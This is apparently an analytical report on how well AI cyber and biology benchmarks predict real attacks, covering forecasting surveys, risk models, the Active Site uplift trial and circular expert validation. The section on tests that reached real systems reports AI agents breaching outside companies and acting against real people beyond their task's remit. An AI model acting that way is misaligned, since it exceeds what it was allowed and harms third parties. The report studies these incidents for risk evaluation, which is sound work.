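Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has a wider view than any one company, judged in 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. But in September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber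 chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen the exploitation of software flaws rise in line with their discovery. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

These statements are compatible because they concern different quantities. AI-assisted attacks can become more common while the total number of attacks stays the same, if attackers start using AI for work they used to do by hand.

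The timing of the autumn rise fits the more demanding prediction fairly well. The NCSC attributes the rise partly to cheap, capable open models, which anyone can download. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites a July estimate that such models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If so, an open model about as capable as April's Mythos Preview would have become available between August and November. But this is only one rise, and the predicted window is four months long. The NCSC also blames widely available ready-made attack software, and officials had been expecting an increase since 2024, before any model could finish The Last Ones.

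The evidence on skill is weaker than the evidence on speed and scale. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. It also described the tools as noisy and so easy to detect, a drawback that wouldn't affect scores on a cyber range that doesn't penalize triggering alerts. Anthropic also found mostly familiar techniques, although one group in China used automated research to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. So far, rising scores seem to have preceded cheaper and faster versions of ordinary attacks.

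A stronger test would use the release dates of open models. AISI could score each new model on the same range, and investigators could count AI-assisted attacks in the weeks before and after its release. If attacks jumped after the release of high-scoring models but not low-scoring ones, a general upward trend would not explain the pattern. Investigators would need to identify which model an attacker had used and keep their detection methods constant.

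### How uncertain losses hide an AI effect

Scores could be compared with worldwide financial losses, but estimates of those losses are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world, and combines the results with figures for security spending. In 2024, victims filed 859,532 complaints with the FBI, reporting losses of $16.6 billion, about 3% of the worldwide estimate.

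Suppose analysts made one such estimate before a powerful model came out and another, independent one a year later. An interval that wide implies a standard error of roughly $270 billion for each estimate and about $390 billion for the difference between them. If AI had added $100 billion of losses, six times all the losses reported to the FBI, the increase would be about a quarter of the standard error of the difference. AI would have to add some $640 billion, more than doubling total losses, before the expected difference reached the usual 5% threshold for significance.

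Repeating the same survey every year would work better, because many of its errors would stay the same and cancel out when years are compared. The FBI's yearly count has this advantage, but it depends on the share of losses that victims report. If that share rose from 3.3% to 4%, the FBI's total would grow by about a fifth with no change in crime.

Defence also complicates the comparison. The $500 billion includes spending on security, so if companies read about alarming test results and bought more protection, estimated losses would rise even if attacks did not. Better protection could also keep thefts flat while attackers became more capable. Narrower outcomes, such as the time from break-in to theft or the number of victims per attacker, are less affected by these problems.

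### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations. Martin's September article says most of them got in by basic means. The same news site reported Google's statement that Gemini had breached three companies. In August, AISI reported an incident of its own. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that its AI agents "took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker has. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work.

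In these unplanned incidents, the models got into systems that no test designer had built. This is evidence, which test ranges cannot provide, that the models' success on ranges does not come only from planted weaknesses. AISI has also tested this deliberately. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to search a working copy of its own research platform for faults, and they found several real ones.

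The incidents do not provide a success rate. Calculating one would require the number of runs in which models had internet access and the number of outside systems they tried to enter, and a failed attempt is less likely to cause a reportable incident. The models also used basic methods, which suggests that the targets were poorly protected.

The incidents also do not show that criminals would get as much help from AI as testers do. Testers may switch safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy, and they have expert staff and large computing budgets. Most criminals have to use a public model with safeguards or a downloadable one that is some months behind. Some avoid the computing costs, though not necessarily the safeguards. The activist in Anthropic's report, for example, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys.

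### From cyber to biology

If cyber tests predict real attacks, biological tests may become more credible too. Developers design both in much the same way, by starting with a threat model, identifying a bottleneck in it, and building a task to test that bottleneck. A model's general ability also accounts for much of its score on either kind of test. If that ability led to real harm in cyber, it would answer the general objection that high scores never matter outside the laboratory. Cyberattacks also provide evidence about attackers, such as how long they take to adopt a new capability and whether skilled attackers benefit first.

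The two fields differ, however, in ways that affect what a score means.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Often immediate and clear | Often slow and ambiguous |
| Physical steps | Few; a model can carry out much of an attack itself | Many; a person usually has to do the laboratory work |
| Attempts | 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024 alone, including fraud | 38 recorded attacks or attempts worldwide in 50 years |
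| Severity | About $19,000 lost per FBI complaint | One success could kill thousands or more |

Feedback matters because it lets a model correct its own mistakes. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI suits attackers better than defenders because an attack either works or doesn't, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success. By that reasoning, biology looks more like defence, because a novice whose cells are dying may not find out for days, and may then not know why.

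The more times an attacker can try, the less reliable each attempt needs to be. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only a 2% chance in two. A score that indicates serious danger in cyber could therefore mean little in biology if attackers there can try only a few times. But even a small chance of success could be unacceptable if one success might start an epidemic, and data on thousands of modest thefts cannot show how scores relate to such rare, extreme events.

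Anterola and colleagues applied the same method for setting risk thresholds to cyber and biology. They produced figures for cyber, though they call their parameters illustrative, but found the evidence on biology too limited to support any.

Since cyber is the easier case, a failure there would be more informative than a success. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks a biological test has a 50% chance of being a good proxy. They also think there is a 90% chance that cyber tests will predict attacks if the biological test is good, and a 70% chance if it isn't. Success in cyber would raise their confidence in the biological test only to 56%, whereas failure would lower it to 25%.

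The type of test matters as well as the subject. The Last Ones requires a model to carry out an attack, while the VCT consists of questions about work that somebody else would have to do. WMDP's cyber questions are a closer counterpart to a biology exam, since they have the same multiple-choice format as its biology questions. Researchers could check whether, among models of similar general ability, scores on those cyber questions predict how far a model gets on a cyber range. If they don't, there is less reason to expect the biology questions to predict laboratory results.

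AISI's results suggest that a model can be much better at separate skills than at completing a whole project. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level, single-skill exercises but finished 30% of its runs on The Last Ones, a cyber range. Most biological tests also examine one skill at a time, and biology has no equivalent range for measuring the difference.

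## Can forecasts connect benchmark scores to the risk of attack?

Biology has no full equivalent of a cyber range, and attacks are infrequent, so turning a biological test score into a level of risk requires some judgement. Some researchers ask experts for conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how probable one event is if another has occurred. Others build models that split the risk into parts and estimate each part.

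### The 2025 survey

In the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised the estimate for 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a stated capability by early 2026.

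The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers and reports that the superforecasters gave similar ones.

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
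| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that developers keep the strongest models' weights private and protect those models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and that major economies make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the forecast rise from 0.3% to 1.25%. The forecast does not show how much each measure contributes. Capable downloadable models are now common, so the full set of measures is not in place.

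The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. When FRI put a similar question to another panel later in 2025, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. "Human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so two people who both answered 0.3% might still disagree about the risk of terrorism.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

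In the second and third rows of the table, the median risk is slightly lower for enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus than for passing a written exam. This is surprising, because the first sounds far more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but experts may also have raised their estimates for the exam because they took the result as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general.

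An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of fast AI progress, in which case the yearly risk of an epidemic is 2%, and a 90% chance of slow progress, in which case the risk is 0.11%. The overall risk is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.11%, or about 0.3%. The expert also thinks AI has a 90% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026 if progress is fast and a 4% chance if it is slow.

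If AI matches them, the probability that progress is fast rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.036), or 71%, and the expert's estimate of the risk rises to about 1.5%. This is the same fivefold increase as in the survey, even though virology skill has no effect on risk in this example and a developer who removed it from a model would not reduce the risk.

The causal question is what would happen if a model gained the skill and nothing else changed. FRI's conditional forecasts may overstate that effect, for the reason in the example. They could also understate it if experts assumed that governments would respond to such a capability with stronger defences. Future surveys could separate the two questions by asking participants to compare two worlds that have the same overall AI progress, but where models are good at virology in only one.

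Conditional forecasts can be useful without a causal interpretation. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, but it helps predict them. Likewise, a high VCT score could be a good warning sign even if virology skill were not the main source of danger.

### When the condition comes true

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then tested five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model, as of April 2025, matched the best team. The condition attached to the 1.5% forecast was therefore met within months of the survey.

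This does not mean the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%, because a consistent forecaster moves to the conditional figure only if nothing else relevant has come to light. Here, the early date was also relevant. If a model can pass the test five years earlier than expected, passing may require less general progress than the experts had assumed. In the invented example, if AI were equally likely to pass whether progress was fast or slow, a pass would provide no information and the estimate would stay at 0.3%.

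The conditional forecasts implied a fivefold jump, but FRI's later survey did not show one. It took place after August 2025, when o3's result was already public, and the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The new question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the panels differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3 or may have been relying on safeguards.

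### Forecasting the Active Site trial

In the later survey, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of the Active Site trial, which gave some novices access to AI for eight weeks of laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes their answers. The survey is a rare case in which researchers could score forecasts about one link between AI capability and an attack.

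| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, but the statistical support is weak. None of their tests comparing one group with the other respondents was significant at the usual 5% level. The closest test (P = 0.065) compared the virologists' forecasts for the AI group with everyone else's. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the samples.

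The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. The superforecasters came much closer to the two success rates, but the virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, which is closer to the actual ratio than the superforecasters' 2.0. The virologists may have misjudged how hard the tasks were for beginners but judged more realistically how much AI would add. Since nearly everyone guessed too high, any group that tended to guess low would also have scored well, whether or not it understood the problem better.

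The trial was too small to score every forecast decisively. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, so the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%, and the overall forecast of 12% may have been right. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which gives a plausible range of about 1% to 13%. The forecast of 27% for this group was clearly too high, and so was the superforecasters' forecast of 16%.

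In FRI's two surveys, forecasters expected high test scores to arrive much later than they did, and overestimated how much the models of 2025 would help novices. Both errors suggest that forecasters had assumed too close a link between doing well on a virology test and helping a beginner in the lab.

### From the trial result to the risk of an outbreak

Three months after the first round, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates also became much more similar, but this may be partly because respondents moved towards the group's view, which could be wrong.

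Respondents also estimated the risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial gave various results. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold gain in success would therefore slightly more than double the estimated risk.

A simple calculation can explain these figures. Suppose a third of the baseline risk comes from people whose chance of success rises in proportion to the trial result, and the rest comes from sources that novice skill does not affect, such as accidents in professional laboratories. A fivefold gain would then raise the risk from 0.3% to 0.3% × (2/3 + 5/3), or 0.7%. A tenfold gain would raise it to 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that respondents gave. Respondents may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with novices accounting for only part of the risk.

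### Attempts, success and harm

An explicit risk model makes such assumptions visible. The usual starting point is

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. Analysts apply the formula to each type of attack separately and add the results. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it.

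When inputs are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some inputs are much less certain than others. The table shows an example with invented values.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.3 | 0.03 to 3 | 58% |
| Chance of success | 1% | 0.33% to 3% | 13% |
| Deaths per success | 1 million | 200,000 to 5 million | 28% |

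Multiplying the central values (0.3 × 0.01 × 1,000,000) gives 3,000 expected deaths a year. If the three uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the plausible range is about 150 to 61,000, or about a factor of 20 in each direction. The last column shows each input's share of the variance on that scale.

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the number of attempts. Learning the exact chance of success, perhaps from very large laboratory trials, would reduce the overall uncertainty only from a factor of 20 to a factor of 17. Learning the exact number of attempts would reduce it to a factor of 7. However, hazard tests and uplift trials concern the chance of success, because that is the input researchers can study experimentally.

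AI can also change several inputs at once. If it tripled the chance of success, expected deaths would rise from 3,000 to 9,000 a year. If twice as many people also tried because the odds were better, expected deaths would rise to 18,000 a year.

### Righetti's model

Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, has built a detailed model of this kind for a single scenario, in which one to five people without a state or terrorist organisation behind them make and release a virus that kills at least 10,000. The model multiplies six factors:

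- the number of people with a given education and enough money
- the share who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also obtain the materials and avoid being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He estimates these separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, graduates in science and technology, and everyone else. The first group has about 150,000 people. If 20% could make the virus and 67% of those could manage the rest of the operation, about 20,000 people would be capable of an attack. If 0.3 in a million of those 20,000 tried each year, and one release in five caused an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.12%. This group accounts for roughly three-quarters of the baseline risk.

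Righetti then assumes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. In the second, it helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges considers satisfactory. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any new safeguards. His 90% range for the 1% figure is 0.15% to 13%.

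Much of this increase comes from assumptions that neither test would check. The next table multiplies Righetti's central values and adds his changes one at a time. The results differ slightly from his, which come from simulations.

| Change added at each step | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Doctorate holders' success doubles, and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
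| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The trial result accounts for only about a third of the increase. Nearly half depends on Righetti's assumption that easier attacks would attract more attackers. This is plausible, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work, but an uplift trial with paid volunteers cannot test it.

The number of people who would try is also the hardest input to estimate. Righetti compared several methods, which gave very different rates per million people a year. Past attempts with biological and similar weapons suggested about 0.01, and plots to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1. Counting people with relevant extreme beliefs gave figures as low as 0.00002, while some answers to the 2025 survey were as high as 100, though Righetti suspected that some participants had misunderstood the question.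 He treated the extremes as bounds and chose 0.03 for science graduates. Public records may also miss most cases. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told him that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year.

Eleven reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, put their own figures into the model. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's, but they had read his estimates and reasoning first. Several of the reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. Righetti notes that his results resemble those of the 2025 survey, but he co-wrote that survey and used its answers in building the model, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation.

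A forecast that multiplies the chances of success at several stages will underestimate the risk if it treats the stages as independent. People who get through a difficult early stage are likely to be unusually able and determined, so their chance at the next stage is higher than average. Righetti warned his reviewers about this problem, but one still objected that laboratory success and operational success were too intertwined to estimate separately.

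A practical advantage of the model is that readers can tell what evidence would change its result. The Active Site trial offers a first comparison, although it used easier, separate tasks instead of a full influenza virus. Its success rates differed by −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −9 to +6, so a ten-point gain looks unlikely for those tasks and the models of mid-2025. A trial built to Righetti's own specification would have 100 participants and, if they were split equally, only about an even chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11%.

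### Why biology has no numerical threshold

Murray and colleagues (2025), at SaferAI, propose a standard procedure for producing such estimates. Anterola and colleagues summarise its six steps: define scenarios, build a risk model for each, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as benchmark scores, estimate what AI adds, and combine the results. The fifth step links a benchmark score to an input of the risk model, such as the chance of completing one stage of an attack.

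The link between benchmark scores and the risk of attack comes largely from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. SaferAI's method also uses language models to simulate experts, which could make the process cheaper, but the models may repeat views from the published literature. The method uses Monte Carlo simulation as well, which draws thousands of random values from each input's range to find the range of the result. This carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them share.

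In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biology to find a threshold that several companies could share. They divided an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it as a weapon, delivering it and evading defences. Most existing tests, including the VCT, concern planning or the laboratory knowledge relevant to enhancement. They required a test that covered all six stages, was widely accepted and left room for stronger models to score higher, but no test met all three requirements.

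Good tests of the early stages would not be enough, because even perfect help with planning leaves the later stages as hard as before. But some stages can be passed by several routes, so the chance of passing them is higher than the estimate for any single route. If an attacker can try three independent ways to acquire materials, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A model that allowed for only one route would underestimate the risk almost threefold.

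Cyberattacks provide some data on each term of the formula. In biology, Anterola and colleagues had no data on how often sophisticated attempts occur, how often they succeed from start to finish, or how many deaths result. They called the available estimates "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors", meaning expert judgments that have not been updated with observed outcomes. They therefore declined to set a numerical threshold.

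They did describe a possible one, in which safeguards would apply if the simulated 90th percentile of AI's uplift exceeded a preset figure, such as twofold, and if the gain came mainly from acquisition, preparation and delivery. A high VCT score would be a precondition, but current models already meet it, so it would no longer distinguish between them.

The rule is cautious because it uses the 90th percentile, so greater uncertainty makes the rule easier to trigger. Active Site's combined estimate of uplift on a typical laboratory task was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which puts the 90th percentile at about 2.1. If the proposed rule applied to this kind of laboratory work, a trial with no significant main result could trigger it.

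This finding does not contradict Righetti's work. He offers a best guess with a wide range. Such a forecast can be reasonable but still too imprecise for a shared threshold, which needs a figure that companies and regulators can check in the same way.

### Does accuracy on near-term questions carry over?

FRI's approach assumes that people who predict observable events well deserve more trust about unobservable ones. This assumption has some merit because good forecasters tend to look for base rates, admit uncertainty and change their minds when they learn something new, and these habits should help with rare events too. Anyone who expected most novices to succeed in the Active Site trial was also wrong about a fact that matters to the risk.

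However, forecasters who can tell 10% from 30% may not be able to tell 0.3% from 1.5%. Ordinary questions give them little practice with such small probabilities, and a single question about a rare event gives almost no feedback. Researchers could get more feedback by pooling many unrelated questions. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 200 independent events a 0.3% chance. On average, 0.6 of them would occur if the forecaster were right, and three would occur if the true chances were 1.5%. Seeing three or more would therefore be good evidence that the estimates were too low. Even then, accuracy about rare floods or bankruptcies might not carry over to bioterrorism, which depends on secret decisions by very few people.

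The Active Site forecasts suggest that people who accurately predict near-term results can still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 respondents who did best on 12 questions about the trial. These respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, but the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference. Outbreak risk also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, which forecasters cannot learn from how novices perform in a laboratory.

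Scoring more forecasts would help if they covered other parts of the chain. Respondents predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size could barely distinguish those two rates, and both concern laboratory success. Forecasters could instead predict how many suspicious orders DNA suppliers will report next year, or how many test orders will get past their screening. The outcomes would provide feedback on attempts and acquisition, where the models have the least data.

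Forecasts as uncertain as these can still inform some decisions. Righetti values the extra deaths in his scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed most of the added risk would be worth having even at the low end of that range. Deciding whether the safeguard should start at a VCT score of 31% or 55% would require much more precise knowledge of how risk changes with the score.

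## When is expert validation circular?

Hazard tests depend on expert judgement at every stage. For a virology exam, specialists decide that novices get stuck on troubleshooting, write questions about it and supply the answers. Other specialists sit the exam, and their scores help a developer set its warning threshold. Experts may then review the test and call it realistic. If these reviewers share the question writers' theory of how attacks fail, their approval adds little evidence for that theory. They may still be right, but they would have approved the test even if the theory were wrong.

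### Contaminated outcomes in hiring and medicine

Personnel psychologists call it criterion contamination when something extraneous affects the outcome they use to check a test. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions at work. The rating may reflect the score as much as the decisions, so the test seems to predict performance. The same could happen when specialists rate an AI model's help with an attack plan if they already know that the model outscores most virologists.

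Expert validation may be circular even when the score is hidden. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* describes laboratory experiments in which managers rated employees more favourably if they had hired them themselves. People who designed a test may be similarly generous when they judge how realistic it is.

The medical counterpart is incorporation bias, which arises when a test's result helps decide who counts as having the disease. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, discuss a study of a blood test for heart failure. Two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure. They saw the chest X-rays but not the blood test results. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. This result shows only that heart size weighed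 heavily in the cardiologists' decisions.

A hazard test could likewise seem more valid than it is. OpenAI's High rating for biology depends partly on scores from tests like the VCT, so a study that used the rating as its outcome would find that the VCT predicts it well.

Incorporation bias usually makes a test look more accurate than it is, so a finding that the test performs poorly can still be valid. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, give the example of a study of scans for children with shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The researchers counted a shunt as faulty if a neurosurgeon decided to operate on it, and the surgeons had almost certainly used the scans to decide. The scans still performed poorly, and their real accuracy was probably even lower.

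### How two measures can share an error

Suppose experts measure the hazard of many AI models in two ways, with a written test and with ratings by a panel. Each measure picks up the true hazard (*T*), an error that the experts share (*S*) and some random noise (*e*):

test = *T* + *S* + *e*₁

rating = *T* + *S* + *e*₂

The shared error might be skill at troubleshooting, if it turned out that attackers fail for other reasons. Models that are good at troubleshooting would then do well on the questions and also impress the panel. If *T*, *S* and the noise are uncorrelated, and *V* stands for the variance each contributes, the correlations are

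*r*(test, rating) = (*V*T + *V*S) / (*V*T + *V*S + *V*e)

*r*(test, true hazard) = √(*V*T / (*V*T + *V*S + *V*e))

The table gives two invented cases.

| | Experts are mostly right | Experts share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from true hazard | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Variance from shared error | 0 | 0.75 |
| Variance from noise | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation between test and rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
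| Correlation of either with true hazard | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The test and the rating agree equally well in both cases. Agreement would still be 0.80 if the shared error contributed all of it, even though neither measure would then track the true hazard.

Consulting more experts of the same kind makes the problem harder to see. If each measure in the second case averaged the judgements of ten experts, the noise would fall to 0.02. The correlation between the measures would rise to 0.98, but each measure's correlation with the true hazard would rise only from 0.22 to 0.25.

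Even a fairly poor third measure can separate the two cases if it does not share the error. If it correlated at 0.7 with the true hazard, it would correlate with the test at 0.63 when the experts are mostly right and at 0.16 when they share an error. Kohn and colleagues describe a similar pattern in medicine. A test looks more accurate than it is if it and the reference standard tend to misclassify the same patients, and less accurate than it is if their errors are independent.

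### Who worked on what

Four of the main works on AI and biological risk are the VCT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, Righetti's risk model and the Active Site trial. Their author lists and acknowledgements share several names.

| Person | Roles |
|---|---|
| Luca Righetti | Wrote the risk model, co-wrote the survey and was a senior author of the trial |
| Jasper Götting, SecureBio | First author of the VCT paper; sat on the trial's adjudication committee and helped with its design and operations |
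| Seth Donoughe, SecureBio | Co-wrote the survey, advised Righetti on the risk model and helped with the trial |
| Jon Sanders, SecureBio | Co-wrote the survey and helped with the trial |
| Joe Torres, Alex Kleinman and Alyssa Mathiowetz, Active Site | Led the trial and advised Righetti on the risk model |

The overlap extends to reviewers and critics. Righetti thanks two peer reviewers, including Coleman Breen, who is listed under SecureBio in the paper by Zhang and colleagues. Ho and Berg, who questioned how much developers' tests show, thank Righetti, Donoughe and Götting for feedback.

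Few people know both virology and language models well, so overlap is likely and doesn't imply bad faith or agreement. Righetti, for example, thanks both Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent, who disagree about whether AI can replace tacit knowledge. Some roles also gave people little influence over the results. Götting's committee used attendance logs and completion times to decide which trial participants counted as regular attenders, without knowing who had access to AI.

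Overlap matters more when one group's opinion is used as evidence for another group's test. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, experts forecast a higher risk of an epidemic if AI matched top virologists on the VCT. Two of the survey's authors worked at SecureBio, which developed the test and then helped show that a model had met this condition. The higher forecast shows that experts regarded a high VCT score as a sign of danger. It would not be evidence that they were right even if the survey team had no connection with SecureBio.

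One of the danger thresholds that Righetti proposes also uses expert opinion as the outcome. A model would cross this threshold if it helped science graduates write attack plans that national-security judges score at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only internet access averaged 3.5. Nobody would carry out the plans, so if the judges gave too much credit for technical detail and too little for avoiding the police, the result would contain the same mistake.

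### A trial that surprised its own field

The Active Site trial shows that overlap need not determine the result. Its designers and most outside forecasters expected a large gain from AI, but the main result showed none. Hong and colleagues, who had chosen the trial's models partly for their VCT scores, concluded that such scores may overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory. If the field is biased towards finding danger, this result is more credible because it goes against that bias. The poor result for the shunt scans was more credible for the same reason.

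Some of those involved, however, might have preferred a reassuring result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Staff from six AI companies helped with design and operations. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over design or implementation. The trial's procedures are a better reason to trust it than any guess about which result its contributors wanted.

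### Developers as their own examiners

A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, which is a different problem from a shared belief. Ho and Berg argue that AI companies have an incentive to under-test or under-report biological capabilities, because a high result brings extra safety work. They suggest placing more trust in outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and RAND.

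Outside testing reduces the conflict of interest but leaves the test just as circular. When SecureBio tests an OpenAI model before release, OpenAI's incentives matter less, but the VCT still reflects its designers' view of what holds attackers back. A new test designed by people with a rival theory could correct a shared mistake, but a developer could still get a falsely low score by running it with weak prompts.

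### What secrecy hides

Test makers have good reasons to keep questions secret, because publishing them could spread dangerous information and let the answers leak into a model's training data. But outsiders then have to trust the test maker, and the people whom test makers trust with the questions often come from the same small field.

Risk models have hidden inputs too. Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic. He multiplies a 40% chance that a known design could start one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds up. The estimate draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti offers further details only to some decision-makers. When a survey asked whether a suitable design exists, the answers clustered around two very different values, so the choice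 of experts could matter a great deal. If he had talked mainly to sceptics and used 5% instead of 40%, the result would have been 2%.

Ho and Berg found that developers often left out details that seemed harmless, such as who had tried to misuse the model and what the testers did to get its best performance, so safety concerns do not explain all the secrecy. Peppin and colleagues also found limited transparency in the research literature. Without such details, an outsider cannot tell an independent check from one in which the same people wrote the test and judged the result.

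### Remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate panels for design and validation | Test writers approving their own work | Both panels hold the same mistaken belief |
| Blinded grading | Graders being swayed by a known score or group | The marking scheme rewards the wrong things |
| Physical or computational scoring | Opinion serving as the outcome | Experts choose the wrong task or pass mark |
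| Preregistration | Researchers picking the outcome after seeing the data | The outcome was a poor choice from the start |
| Adversarial collaboration | One school of thought designing the test alone | Both sides share an error |
| Outside audit of secret questions | Readers having to take the test maker's word | The auditors share the test maker's beliefs |

Work published in 2026 uses blinding, physical scoring and preregistration. In the Active Site trial, participants submitted samples under secret codes. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected them, and staff tested the two groups' samples together. A machine counted living cells, and an outside company sequenced the DNA. Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome in advance.

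Parry and colleagues describe another use of preregistration. Before the trial's results were known, forecasters recorded how different results would change their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. This makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as irrelevant afterwards.

Physical scoring still involves judgement. After the trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production from 100 billion to 20 billion genome copies per millilitre, because participants had received only small volumes of DNA. They matched the new mark to what their own staff could achieve. They did not yet know which group was which, so they could not have chosen the mark to favour either one. But the pass mark affects how many novices count as successful without AI, and researchers may use that number as a baseline for later trials.

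Computational scoring has a similar limit, because a program that grades DNA designs applies rules that experts wrote. Cyber tests can have more objective outcomes, such as whether a model reaches a protected database, but experts still decide how the practice network resembles a real one.

Some studies separate roles without using separate panels. In the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers who collected the human data could not see the unpublished answers, so they could not steer participants towards the right ones. However, they were on the same team as people from SecureBio.

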